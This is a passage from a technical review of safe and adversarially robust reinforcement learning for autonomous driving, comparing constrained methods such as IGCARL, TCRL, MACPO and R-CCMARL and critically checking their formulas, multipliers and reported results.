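If both updates settle, the multiplier no longer changes, so the cost either equals the limit or lies below it with $\lambda = 0$. The final policy therefore meets the limit on average under the training conditions. Xu and colleagues state that such updates converge if the learning rates are suitable and the noise is bounded, but only to a local optimum, so a better policy may exist. An adversary that keeps learning makes convergence harder because it changes the cost used to update the multiplier.

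Convergence wouldn't make training itself safe, because the policy can break the limit while the multiplier is too small. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* that constraints of this kind can still permit violations, especially early in training or when conditions differ from those in training. If the network can't represent any policy that meets the limit, the updates never settle, and the multiplier keeps growing until the reward hardly matters.

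### How IGCARL constrains the policy

Fan and colleagues published IGCARL in October 2025. At each step, its collision-seeking adversary chooses a target acceleration $a^{adv}$ that it wants the ego vehicle to carry out, such as +5 m/s² when the vehicle should brake. A separate procedure then looks for a distortion $\delta$ that makes

$$\left\| a^{adv} - \pi(o + \delta) \right\|^2$$

as small as possible. It takes 50 steps of size $\varepsilon/50$, so no entry of the observation changes by more than $\varepsilon$. The procedure uses gradients of the driving policy, which means the attacker needs full access to the ego vehicle's network. The update formula as printed adds the gradient, which would push the action away from the target. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, a follow-up from the same group, subtract it.

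The driving policy maximizes its return under two constraints, with limits $d_1$ and $d_2$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(Q_1^{adv}(o, a),\ Q_2^{adv}(o, a)\big)\big] \le d_1, \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(o') - \pi(o))^2\big] \le d_2$$

The first constraint is on collision risk. It uses $Q^{adv}(o, a)$, the adversary's estimate of the future collision reward if the ego vehicle accelerates by $a$ now. The adversary learns two such estimates. Fan and colleagues apply the constraint to the action the policy chooses on the clean observation $o$, because training on distorted input could otherwise make the policy respond wrongly to undistorted traffic. The estimate covers several future steps, so it can be high for a hasty acceleration well before a crash.

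However, if the adversary hasn't yet learned to cause collisions, the estimate will be low for every action, and the policy will meet the constraint without becoming safer. Taking the smaller of the two estimates adds to the problem. If they are 0.005 and 0.03, the constraint uses 0.005 and the action passes a limit of 0.01.

Besides collisions, the estimate includes a bonus for varied actions, because the adversary learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that adds this bonus to its value estimates. With the paper's setting of 0.1, an adversary that chose actions uniformly from a range scaled to between −1 and 1 would get a bonus of about 0.07 per step. That is seven times the limit of 0.01, so the limit doesn't amount to a 1% limit on collisions.

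The second constraint, policy consistency, keeps the action under a distorted observation $o'$ close to the action under the clean one. On the same scaled range, a limit of 0.01 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.1, or 0.76 m/s². Because the limit applies to an average, a policy also meets it if the attack changes nothing in 99 of 100 steps and shifts the acceleration by 7.6 m/s² in the other. One such shift, from braking at 3.8 m/s² to accelerating at 3.8 m/s², could put the vehicle in front of an oncoming car. Unlike the collision-risk constraint, policy consistency doesn't take danger into account, so a policy that accelerates into traffic equally with and without the attack meets it perfectly.

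### How quickly IGCARL's multipliers can rise

Each constraint has its own multiplier, with a step size of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and a limit of 0.01. Fan and colleagues don't report the multipliers' values, so the following calculation is not theirs. It assumes that a multiplier starts at zero and that the measured cost stays at 0.05. Each update then adds

$$5 \times 10^{-5} \times (0.05 - 0.01) = 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

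Training lasts 3,000 episodes of at most 30 steps, or 90,000 steps. With one update per step, the multiplier ends at 0.18.

At that multiplier value, the constraint penalizes an action with an estimated collision cost of 1, a near-certain crash, by 0.18, while the vehicle receives a reward of 0.8 for a single step at 12 m/s. Even if the measured cost had been 1 throughout training, the multiplier would have reached only about 4.5. In the invented example above, it has to reach 120, which would take 60 million updates at this rate.

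This is why researchers call such constraints soft. The policy can still break the limit, and doing so only lowers its score by an amount that depends on the step size and the length of training. With a multiplier of 0.18, the stated limit of 0.01 matters very little, and the constraint acts like a small fixed penalty. The crash penalty in the reward and the practice against an adversary may then account for most of the policy's safety.

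The multipliers could have been larger if they started above zero or if the program updated them several times per step. The policy might also have met both limits early, in which case small multipliers would not be a problem. Plots of the multipliers and the two measured costs over training would show which happened.

### The left-turn results

Fan and colleagues tested IGCARL on the left turn in the SUMO simulator, with 200 evaluation episodes. SAC-Lag adds a multiplier to soft actor-critic but trains without an adversary. Rong and colleagues describe FNI as limiting a danger signal, which its designers call fear, while a second agent tries to raise it. The table gives success rates as percentages and includes standard deviations of 3 points or more.

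| Method | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100.0 | 41.3 ± 31.5 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| SAC | 100.0 | 99.2 | 35.4 ± 19.8 | 6.5 ± 7.0 |
| TD3 | 74.4 ± 15.1 | 57.0 ± 22.1 | 3.4 | 5.3 |
| SAC-Lag | 100.0 | 98.5 | 16.8 | 4.8 ± 3.7 |
| FNI | 100.0 | 90.4 | 50.3 | 7.0 |
| DARRL | 98.5 ± 3.4 | 97.4 | 57.3 ± 23.3 | 68.2 |
| IGCARL | 100.0 | 96.0 ± 4.0 | 74.5 | 87.2 |
| IGCARL, collision rate | 0.0 | 4.0 ± 4.0 | 25.5 | 12.8 |

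IGCARL is clearly the strongest method at the two larger bounds. SAC-Lag's performance drops sharply there, so a cost limit gives little protection when the policy trains only on clean observations. Without an attack, IGCARL averages 12.57 m/s, only about 4% slower than SAC-Lag.

The abstract claims that IGCARL improves the success rate by at least 27.9% over earlier methods. This is a relative figure from the largest attack bound, ε = 0.05, where IGCARL succeeded in 87.17% of episodes and DARRL in 68.17%, a difference of 19 percentage points. IGCARL crashed in the remaining 12.83% of its episodes. The claim doesn't hold at ε = 0.01, where plain SAC, SAC-Lag and DARRL all did slightly better than IGCARL. Those differences are smaller than IGCARL's own spread, so they show only that IGCARL has no advantage against weak attacks.

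IGCARL and DARRL both did better at a bound of 0.05 than at 0.03. This is odd because an attacker with the larger bound can make every change possible under the smaller one, so the best attack on a given policy can't become weaker. Fan and colleagues don't explain the result. They may have trained separate policies for each bound, and those trained at 0.05 may have turned out better. Alternatively, the attacker may have missed the most damaging distortions at 0.05, in which case 87.17% overstates how well the policy would do against a stronger attacker.

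The number of training runs may also have varied between test conditions. If each run contributed 200 episodes, its success rate must be a multiple of 0.5%. The published averages would then fit five runs without an attack and at ε = 0.01, four at ε = 0.03, and three at ε = 0.05. In that case, the main comparison would use three runs per method.

The paper has no numerical ablation measuring how performance changes when each constraint is removed. It illustrates each constraint with a drawing of one turn, in which the vehicle crashes without the constraint and brakes with it. The results therefore can't show how much either constraint contributed, or whether training against the adversary alone would have done as well. Researchers could test this by training four versions of the policy against the same adversary, with neither constraint, only the first, only the second, and both.

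Fan and colleagues also tested random noise of size 0.05. IGCARL's action changed by no more than 0.15, while DARRL's occasionally changed by more than 0.2. In a separate test with one-step distortions, TD3 had the steadiest actions of the earlier methods, but it succeeded in only about 5% of turns under the strongest attack. Small changes in action are therefore a poor sign of safety, which is a reason to doubt that the consistency constraint is enough on its own.

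The transfer test changed the traffic density but kept the junction and the type of attack the same. IGCARL's success rate was about 10% higher than DARRL's at ε = 0.05. The test shows that the policy copes with lighter and heavier traffic, but it provides little evidence of how the policy would perform on other roads or against other attackers.

### DARRL before it and CARRL after it

He, Huang and Lv (2024) introduced DARRL in *Trustworthy autonomous driving via defense-aware robust reinforcement learning against worst-case observational perturbations*. It combines an attacker that distorts observations to cause collisions with a constrained driving policy. The policy maximizes its return while keeping the attack's effect on both its actions and its cost within set bounds. They tested DARRL on a highway, an on-ramp and an intersection. IGCARL later kept the general design but let the attacker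 plan over many steps.

In January 2026, Wei and colleagues followed IGCARL with CARRL, in which the attacker can distort at most five steps per episode and must choose when to attack. They argue that danger on real roads is concentrated in a few moments, and that constant attack leaves the policy too little normal driving to learn from. Half of each training batch comes from attacked steps, and a consistency constraint applies only to that half. Across five training runs, each tested on 500 episodes, CARRL succeeded in 96.3% of left turns at ε = 0.03, 95.6% at 0.05 and 61.3% at 0.07.

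These numbers can't be compared with IGCARL's because Wei and colleagues limited the attacker to five steps and didn't test IGCARL. Their results show how unstable the comparison methods are. Without any attack, DARRL succeeded in 81.7% of turns in their tests and 98.5% in the IGCARL paper, although the same group modeled the same left turn in both. That gap of nearly 17 points is almost as large as IGCARL's 19-point lead.

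### TCRL and attacks that build up over time

TCRL, which Xu and colleagues published in February 2026, defends against distortions that grow from one step to the next. Their driving example is a light aimed at a vehicle's camera that slowly becomes brighter. At first the system misplaces the lane markings slightly, and later it mistakes the glare for a marking and steers into oncoming traffic. If $p_t$ is the distortion at step $t$, the attacker must satisfy

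$$\|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar{\epsilon}_t, \qquad \bar{\epsilon}_t = \bar{\epsilon}_{t-1} + \alpha\,\|p_{t-1}\|$$

The distortion can't change abruptly between steps, but the permitted change grows with the distortion already in place. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a first permitted change of 0.01, the largest distortions in the first three steps are 0.01, 0.021 and 0.034. The experiments also imposed an overall bound on the perturbation.

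TCRL doesn't need a trained attacker to estimate the danger. It calculates which actions the policy might take under any distortion within the bound and assumes that the most costly of them will happen. For a state $s$ and action $a$, the worst-case cost is

$$\underline{Q}_c(s, a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[c(s, a) + \gamma \max_{a' \in \Omega(s')} \underline{Q}_c(s', a')\right]$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Omega(s')$ is the set of actions that some permitted distortion of $s'$ could produce. Suppose the policy brakes at 3 m/s² on the true observation, but distortions could produce anything from braking at 4 to accelerating at 1. If accelerating is the most dangerous action in that range, the formula uses its cost. The constraint then keeps this worst-case total below the limit.

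Finding $\Omega$ exactly is too hard for a neural network, so Xu and colleagues compute an upper and a lower bound on the action. This range can include actions that no distortion would produce, which makes the estimate too pessimistic. The paper's formula for training the cost network has a minimum where it should have a maximum, so implementing it as printed would estimate the mildest attack.

Two more constraints apply to the reward. The first limits how strongly rewards at different steps correlate, so that an attacker can't easily learn the reward from its history. The second limits sudden changes in the distribution of rewards. The first constraint may not suit driving well, because a car's speed changes little from one step to the next, so rewards based on speed will correlate strongly during any smooth trip.

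Xu and colleagues tested TCRL on simulated robots, not in road traffic. A ball or a simple car had to circle a hazard or run between two boundaries, and it incurred costs for entering forbidden areas or speeding. The table gives the average cost under their strongest time-linked attack. The last column shows the lowest cost among three other methods using the same learning algorithm.

| Task | TCRL | TCRL without the worst-case cost constraint | TCRL without the reward constraints | Best other method |
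|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 3.84 | 17.54 | 0.00 | 25.32 |
| Ball, run | 1.56 | 27.60 | 2.73 | 29.32 |
| Car, circle | 2.38 | 4.75 | 2.46 | 2.72 |
| Car, run | 0.18 | 20.52 | 0.00 | 0.36 |

The cost rose in all four tasks without the worst-case cost constraint, which shows that the constraint matters. IGCARL lacks such evidence. The reward constraints raised the reward in every task, but in two tasks the cost was zero without them.

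The paper's headline result is that TCRL reduces cost by a factor of up to 190.77. This figure compares TCRL with a policy trained only with random noise, which had a cost of 34.52 in the last task. The best other method had a cost of 0.36 in that task, twice that of TCRL. In the car's circle task, the improvement from 2.72 to 2.38 is well within the spread of the results.

Another result casts more doubt on the worst-case claim. Against an attacker that maximizes cost without linking its distortions over time, TCRL had a higher cost in all four tasks than a method trained against that attacker. In the ball's circle task, TCRL's cost was 15.56 and the other method's was 8.58. A worst-case constraint should cover this attack too, because the set $\Omega$ includes every distortion within the bound. In practice, TCRL relies on a learned estimate and a multiplier, and errors in either can leave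 the constraint unmet.

### Signs that constrained training is failing

An oscillating multiplier is the easiest problem to see, because the measured cost swings above and below the limit with it. A common remedy, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020, is to update the multiplier with a PID controller, a standard feedback rule in engineering. With $e = \hat{C} - d$ for the current excess cost, it sets

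$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\, e + K_I \sum e + K_D\, \Delta\right)$$

where $\Delta$ is the latest rise in cost. The plain update has only the middle term, a running sum, which stays high after the cost has fallen. The first term lowers the multiplier as soon as the cost drops below the limit, and the third raises it while the cost is still climbing. TCRL uses this rule with a $K_I$ of 0.005, which is 100 times IGCARL's step size, although the tasks have different cost scales. *CSPO* (2026) notes that the rule brings more settings to tune. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further, with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

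Giving each state its own multiplier would bring the constraint closer to a limit that applies at every moment, but it makes oscillation worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to the network that outputs the multipliers, which can penalize safe states because they resemble dangerous ones nearby. The network can also lose the penalty it learned for a dangerous state once the policy stops visiting that state.

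An attack that fools the policy can also fool a learned cost estimate. A cost network that receives the distorted observation may rate a dangerous turn as safe, and the multiplier may then fall while crashes increase. IGCARL partly avoids this by estimating collision risk from the clean observation, which is available in a simulator but not on the road. The simulator also records every collision, so engineers can compare the estimated cost with the actual count. If the estimate stays flat while collisions increase, they shouldn't trust the constraint.

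Excessive caution appears as low speed and unfinished trips. Without an attack, CARRL averaged 10.98 m/s, 15% slower than PPO, and both completed every turn. TCRL earned 7% to 17% less reward without an attack than the unprotected version of its algorithm. The strongest time-linked attack was meant to lower TCRL's reward, but TCRL earned more under it than with no attack in all four tasks. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward under attack to a defensive strategy that gives up reward in normal conditions.

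Even when none of these problems appears, the policy may satisfy the constraint only on average. Yu and colleagues report that their method met the usual standard of success, a limit on mean cost, in all six of their test settings. But in the ball's circle task, the method trained against the cost-maximizing attacker had a mean cost of 8.58 with a standard deviation of 39.47. Costs can't be negative, so a spread this wide means that most results were far below the mean and a few were very high.

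TCRL's constraint uses the worst distortion instead of an average over distortions, but it still averages over starting positions and over how the surroundings behave. A driving policy could therefore satisfy the constraint exactly and still crash in the rare case where an oncoming driver speeds up halfway through the turn.

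## Training several vehicles together under safety constraints

Connected vehicles that cross a junction or merge onto a motorway can learn as a team. Whether they crash then depends on several policies that all change together during training, which makes a limit on expected cost harder to measure and enforce than for one vehicle.

Suppose vehicle A drives straight through a junction while vehicle B turns left across its path. As long as B waits for large gaps, A crashes in 0.5% of episodes, below its limit of 1%. After its next update, B turns earlier, and A's crash rate rises to 3% although A's policy hasn't changed. A's Lagrange multiplier rises in response, so A learns to slow down. This opens more gaps, which encourages B to turn even earlier. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity, because each vehicle's environment changes while it learns.

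Wang and colleagues measured how much deceiving one vehicle harms the others. They tested three vehicles at a T-junction using MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO with no safety constraint. When an attacker distorted only vehicle 3's camera image, vehicle 3's success rate fell from 78% to 10%, vehicle 2's from 66% to 10%, and vehicle 1's from 100% to 60%.

### A limit for the team or for each vehicle

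With $N$ vehicles and $C_i$ as the cost of vehicle $i$ in an episode, a designer can limit the total or limit each vehicle separately:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}[C_i] \le D \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}[C_i] \le d_i \ \text{ for every } i$$

The invented crash rates below show what a team limit can hide. They assume that team cars crash only with cars outside the team, so no crash is counted twice.

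| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Team B | 0.1% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 2.9% |

Both teams meet a team limit of 3%, and team B looks slightly safer. But vehicle 3 in team B crashes 27 times as often as its partners, and the team's low average does not protect its passengers. Team B would fail a limit of 1% per vehicle.

Individual limits have the opposite weakness, because the total number of crashes they allow grows with the number of vehicles. If a hundred vehicles each meet a 1% limit, an average of one vehicle can still crash per run. A designer who wants to protect each vehicle's passengers and also limit crashes across the whole junction therefore needs both kinds of limit.

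Dividing a team limit equally can also make the task impossible. Suppose one vehicle needs a crash-rate limit of at least 2% to complete a left turn, while another going straight needs only 0.2%. If each gets 1%, the left-turning vehicle stays at the stop line. *SafeDiSTL* (2026) divides the cost of a joint violation, rather than the limit, among the agents, based partly on how sensitive the violation is to each agent's action.

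### MACPO and what its guarantee assumes

*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) introduced the main algorithms with a limit for each agent. It uses a constrained Markov game in which all agents share one reward but each has its own costs and limits. Gu, Kuba and colleagues point out that two cars can each behave safely by their own standards and still collide if both enter an unprotected junction unaware of each other.

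Their first algorithm, MACPO, updates the agents one at a time in random order. Each agent takes into account the new policies of those that have already updated, and makes only a small change to its own. The safety argument rests on a bound on how far one agent's expected cost can rise when everyone's policy changes:

$$C_i(\text{new}) \le C_i(\text{old}) + L_i + \nu_i \sum_{h=1}^{N} D_h^{\max}, \qquad \nu_i = \frac{4\gamma \max|A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

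Here $C_i$ is the expected discounted cost, and $L_i$ is the estimated change in cost from agent $i$'s own update. $D_h^{\max}$ is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, over all states, between agent $h$'s old and new policies. $A_i$ measures how much more an action costs than the agent's average action in the same state. If every agent keeps the right-hand side below its limit, every new joint policy meets all the limits. Gu and colleagues also prove that the team's return never falls.

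The permitted changes are tiny. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a largest $|A_i|$ of 1, $\nu_i$ is 39,600. If an agent's cost is 0.01 below its limit and $L_i$ is zero, the agents' divergences may total at most about 0.00000025. A vehicle that turns early half the time could reach that total by raising its probability of turning early from 50% to 50.04%.

The proof also assumes that the algorithm has the exact value of every action in every state. Each agent's cost can depend only on the state and its own action, so a collision caused by two simultaneous moves has to be counted in the cost of the next state. The proof further assumes that every member of the team follows the algorithm. A human driver or a traffic adversary counts as part of the environment, and the proof assumes that the environment doesn't change between measurement and update.

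The practical version of MACPO replaces these requirements with approximations. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes agent $i$'s update as

$$\max_{\Delta\theta_i}\ g_i^\top \Delta\theta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i + b_i^\top \Delta\theta_i \le 0, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta\theta_i^\top H_i\, \Delta\theta_i \le \delta$$

where $\Delta\theta_i$ is the change in the network's parameters, $g_i$ and $b_i$ are the slopes of the reward and the cost, and $c_i$ is the estimated cost minus the limit. $H_i$ turns a parameter change into an average divergence, which must stay below $\delta$. If a vehicle's estimated cost is 0.012 and its limit is 0.010, $c_i$ is 0.002, so the update must lower the cost by at least 0.002 according to a straight-line approximation. The real cost can curve away from that line. When no permitted update meets the limit,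 MACPO ignores the reward and takes a step that only lowers the cost. As *SafeDiSTL* notes, the practical updates don't guarantee that every trajectory satisfies the constraint.

The second algorithm, MAPPO-Lagrangian, gives each agent its own Lagrange multipliers and is simpler to program. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that MAPPO-Lagrangian doesn't guarantee that hard constraints are met. Gu and colleagues ran five gradient steps per update in their experiments, which they acknowledge can be too few to solve the constrained problem early in training.

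In tests on simulated robots whose body parts were separate agents, both algorithms reduced safety costs to almost zero, while methods without constraints kept violating the limits. However, all the agents belonged to one machine with one goal, and there was no attacker.

### Leaders and followers

In MACPO, a vehicle accounts for its partners' latest policies but has no model of how they will respond to its next move. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Bilevel Optimization in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng and Gu, 2024) adds such a model by giving two vehicles fixed roles. The leader chooses its action first, and the follower responds after seeing that choice. The problem has two levels because the leader must predict the follower's best response to choose well. Each vehicle has its own reward and its own cost limit.

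The table shows how this works in a hypothetical merge. The leader is on the main road, the follower is on the side road, and each has a cost limit of 0.01.

| Leader's action | Follower's action | Leader's return | Follower's return | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates | Merges | 8 | 9 | 0.2 |
| Accelerates | Waits | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Slows down | Merges | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| Slows down | Waits | 4 | 4 | 0 |

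If the leader accelerates, the follower would prefer to merge, but its limit forces it to wait. If the leader slows down, the follower merges. The leader compares the two outcomes, 10 and 7, and accelerates. The order of moves determines which vehicle goes first, so the vehicles avoid the hesitation that can occur when both choose at once. This order also favors the leader, and Zheng and Gu found that leaders usually earned more than followers.

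When vehicles choose from a few discrete actions, the CSQ algorithm checks every combination of their actions. Two vehicles with five actions each have 25 combinations, but five vehicles have 3,125. A second algorithm, CS-MADDPG, handles continuous steering and throttle. It trains a network for each vehicle and uses Lagrange multipliers for the safety constraints.

Zheng and Gu tested two vehicles in highway-env, a simple driving simulator. In the merge, CSQ had no collisions once training had settled, while Bi-AC, an earlier leader-follower method without constraints, still crashed about 10% of the time. At an intersection, CS-MADDPG earned very close to the same rewards as MACPO, with a slightly higher safety rate. The largest gain came on a two-lane racetrack, where CS-MADDPG earned several times the reward of the other methods. Zheng and Gu attribute this to the follower receiving the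 leader's action and reacting sooner, so the advantage comes partly from extra information, not only from the algorithm.

They also prove that CSQ's estimates converge, but under assumptions that driving doesn't meet. The proof assumes that training visits every state and tries every action infinitely often, including crashes. It also assumes that every state has at least one safe action, but a car that already has too little room to brake has none. The proof applies to a table with a separate entry for each state and action, whereas the tested algorithms use neural networks.

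Their tests don't include an attacker, although the leader's message is an obvious target because the follower depends on it. In the merge above, a false message that the leader is slowing down would make the follower merge in front of an accelerating car, at a cost of 0.2.

### R-CCMARL's shared policy and its attacker

Wang and colleagues' 2025 method, R-CCMARL, includes such deception in training. The vehicles share one network, so any of them can go straight or turn. Each vehicle receives a colour image from one camera and five numbers: its throttle, speed, steering, distance from the road centre and angle to the road. It reduces these to a set of features, which it shares with its neighbours.

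Each vehicle combines its neighbors' features into a single summary. This follows mean-field theory, which treats many interactions as one interaction with an average neighbor. The network's weight on the summary starts at zero, so a vehicle initially drives on its own observations and relies on shared information only as training makes it useful.

The attacker knows the network's parameters and alters a targeted vehicle's camera image in 20 steps to push the network's output towards more throttle and reversed steering. The neighbors then receive features computed from the altered image. The five numbers stay accurate, which gives the vehicle some protection that it would lose if its speed or position sensors were faulty.

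Wang and colleagues set the attack strength ε to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their printed formula, each pixel can change by up to 0.1 at every step with no cap on the total, so 20 steps could in principle move a pixel across its whole range. This ε therefore doesn't limit the total perturbation, as a perturbation bound usually does, and can't be compared with the bounds in Fan and colleagues' left-turn tests.

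### Measuring the risk and dividing it

R-CCMARL calculates collision risk from the time that two vehicles spend in the same place. It treats each vehicle as a circle as wide as the vehicle's diagonal and assumes that both keep their current speed and heading. The conflict zone is the area around the crossing of their paths where the circles could touch. If the vehicles occupy it during the time intervals $I_1$ and $I_2$, the risk for that pair is

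$$P_{\text{risk}} = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_1 \cup I_2|}$$

Suppose one vehicle will be in the zone from 2.0 to 3.0 seconds from now and the other from 2.5 to 4.0. They are in the zone together for 0.5 seconds, and at least one is there for 2.0 seconds, so the risk is 0.5/2.0 = 0.25.

A vehicle's total risk combines its risks with all the others:

$$P_{\text{tot}} = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{N-1} (1 - P_{\text{risk},j})$$

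If the same vehicle has a risk of 0.4 with a third vehicle, its total risk is $1 - 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.55$. The formula treats the two risks as independent, although a single decision to brake can change both.

The overlap is easy to compute, but it isn't a true collision probability. If one car is in the zone from 0 to 10 seconds and another from 4 to 5 seconds, the measured risk is only 0.1, although the first car is there throughout the other's crossing. Two cars that miss each other by a tenth of a second have a measured risk of zero. The measure also requires paths that cross, so it doesn't cover rear-end collisions between cars in the same lane.

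To divide the risk, Wang and colleagues calculate how much the total would fall without a given vehicle:

$$\text{Credit}_i = \prod_{j \ne i} (1 - P_{\text{risk},j}) - \prod_{j} (1 - P_{\text{risk},j})$$

In the example, leaving out the vehicle that causes the 0.25 risk lowers the total risk from 0.55 to 0.40, so that vehicle's credit is 0.15. Leaving out only the other vehicle lowers the total to 0.25, so its credit is 0.30. The credits add up to 0.45, less than the total risk of 0.55, so this rule can't simply divide a team limit into individual limits.

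At every step, a vehicle receives a safety score of $1 - P_{\text{tot}}$, and a network $S_\theta$ learns to predict the discounted sum of future scores. The policy update favors actions whose reward and safety exceed the predictions. As printed, the update formula also adds the credit, which is never negative, so a vehicle would benefit from contributing more risk. The method's purpose suggests that the credit should be subtracted. Because the update adds reward and safety, a vehicle can still offset lower safety with faster progress.

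The credit also does not account for fault. If one car drives straight with priority and another cuts across its path, both have the same pair risk, although only the second needs to change its behavior.

### The consistency penalty and the learned barrier

Like IGCARL, R-CCMARL penalizes the difference between a vehicle's decisions with clean and distorted observations. The policy $\pi$ gives a probability distribution over steering and throttle. With $s$ for the clean observations, including those from neighbors, and $s_A$ for the attacked ones, the penalty is

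$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(s_A)\big)}$$

This penalty is an upper bound on the change in the probability of any set of actions. A divergence of 0.02 gives a penalty of 0.1, so if the vehicle brakes with probability 0.7 on clean observations, it still brakes with probability at least 0.6 under attack.

During training, the vehicle acts on clean observations, and the program uses the attacked observations only to compute the penalty. The policy is therefore trained to be consistent in situations that arise from normal driving. After several seconds of a real attack on its observations, the vehicle may be out of position or moving too fast, in a situation that this training rarely covers.

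The other part of the method resembles a control barrier function, a function of the state whose value may shrink only slowly as danger approaches. Wang and colleagues use their safety network for this purpose, so $h = S_\theta$, and require

$$\frac{dh}{dt} + \omega\,(h - e) \ge 0$$

with a threshold $e$ of 0.1 and a positive constant $\omega$. If $\omega$ is 1 per second and $h$ is 0.6, the safety value may fall by at most 0.5 per second. At 0.2 it may fall by at most 0.1 per second, and at the threshold it may not fall at all.

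This condition would keep a vehicle safe if $h$ correctly identified the safe states and the vehicle always met the condition. R-CCMARL ensures neither, so its barrier does not guarantee safety. It uses a network to estimate $h$ from experience and Lagrange multipliers to turn violations into a soft penalty during training, but it does not check or correct the vehicle's actions on the road. The filter in *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) instead corrects the policy's commands at run time to keep explicit margins between vehicles and from lane edges.

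The threshold also seems too low to matter. By the printed definition, the safety value includes the current step's score of $1 - P_{\text{tot}}$, and all later scores are at least zero. A vehicle with a total risk of 0.55 therefore has a safety value of at least 0.45 and counts as safe. Unless the program rescales the value, a state can count as unsafe only if the total risk exceeds 0.9. Wang and colleagues chose the threshold by trying several values and note that the results are sensitive to it.

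### What the three-vehicle tests found

The tests ran 50 episodes per condition in the CARLA simulator. At the T-junction, vehicle 1 went straight while vehicles 2 and 3 turned left. The "risk-only" version of R-CCMARL keeps the risk score and credit but leaves out the consistency penalty and the barrier. The table gives the share of episodes in which each vehicle reached its goal.

| Method | Vehicles attacked | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
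|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | None | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| MAPPO | All | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Risk-only | None | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Risk-only | All | 0.78 | 0.08 | 0.70 |
| R-CCMARL | None | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| R-CCMARL | All | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

Without an attack, most of the improvement comes from the risk score. Under attack, the consistency penalty and the barrier together raise vehicle 2's success rate from 0.08 to 0.78. The experiment removed both at once, so it can't show whether the barrier contributed anything.

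Attacking a single vehicle reduced R-CCMARL's average team reward almost as much as attacking all three. The reward was 203 without an attack, 142 when only vehicle 2 was attacked, and 137 when all three were.

Individual success rates also don't show how often the whole team succeeds, which Wang and colleagues don't report. With rates of 0.90, 0.78 and 0.84, all three vehicles may have arrived in anywhere from 52% to 78% of episodes, depending on how often their failures happened together.

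A harder test used a four-way intersection with seven other cars. The comparison method was ERNIE, which trains a team to respond similarly to slightly different observations. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes ERNIE as penalizing changes in an agent's decision under a bounded distortion. The ERNIE paper, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023), includes tests on simulated traffic networks, so Wang and colleagues had to adapt the method to driving by using their own network.

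| Method | Vehicles attacked | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | None | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| ERNIE | Vehicle 2 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| ERNIE | All | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| R-CCMARL | None | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| R-CCMARL | Vehicle 2 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| R-CCMARL | All | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

R-CCMARL is clearly better when the attacker targets all the vehicles. But even in ordinary dense traffic without an attack, each vehicle fails in 20% to 24% of episodes, so at least one vehicle fails in 24% or more of them. Failures include both collisions and leaving the road, and the paper doesn't separate the two. This failure rate isn't close to safe, however well the vehicles resist distorted images.

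R-CCMARL's advantage under attack may also be smaller against other attackers. Wang and colleagues tested with the same attack that R-CCMARL trained against, while ERNIE was trained with its own method. An attack that neither method had trained against would give a fairer comparison. The tests used only 50 episodes, so a success rate near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.07, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

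Several published numbers need checking. R-CCMARL's three risk values with vehicle 1 under attack are the same in the denser scene as at the T-junction, which may be a copying error. ERNIE's success rates are the same whether the attacker targets vehicle 1 or vehicle 2. Its rate of 0.81 is also impossible with 50 episodes, because every possible rate is a multiple of 0.02.

Even where the risk values are correct, they are weak evidence, because a vehicle that crashes early stops accumulating risk. A method can therefore have a lower measured risk because its vehicles crash sooner. Wang and colleagues use this to explain why ERNIE's total risk was almost equal to R-CCMARL's when all vehicles were under attack.

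They also write that R-CCMARL had lower risk for every vehicle in the denser scene without an attack, but in their table vehicle 3's risk was 11.8 with R-CCMARL and 9.5 with ERNIE. (I have left out the minus signs that the paper puts in front of risk.) The three vehicles' risks add up to 12.8 for R-CCMARL and 17.5 for ERNIE, so a limit on the team's total would have favored R-CCMARL even though its most exposed vehicle was less safe than with ERNIE.

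### Assigning responsibility for avoidable risk

*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) gives each vehicle its own cost limit and assigns responsibility according to what the vehicle could have done differently. The task is merging from an on-ramp in highway-env, where learning vehicles share the road with simulated human drivers.

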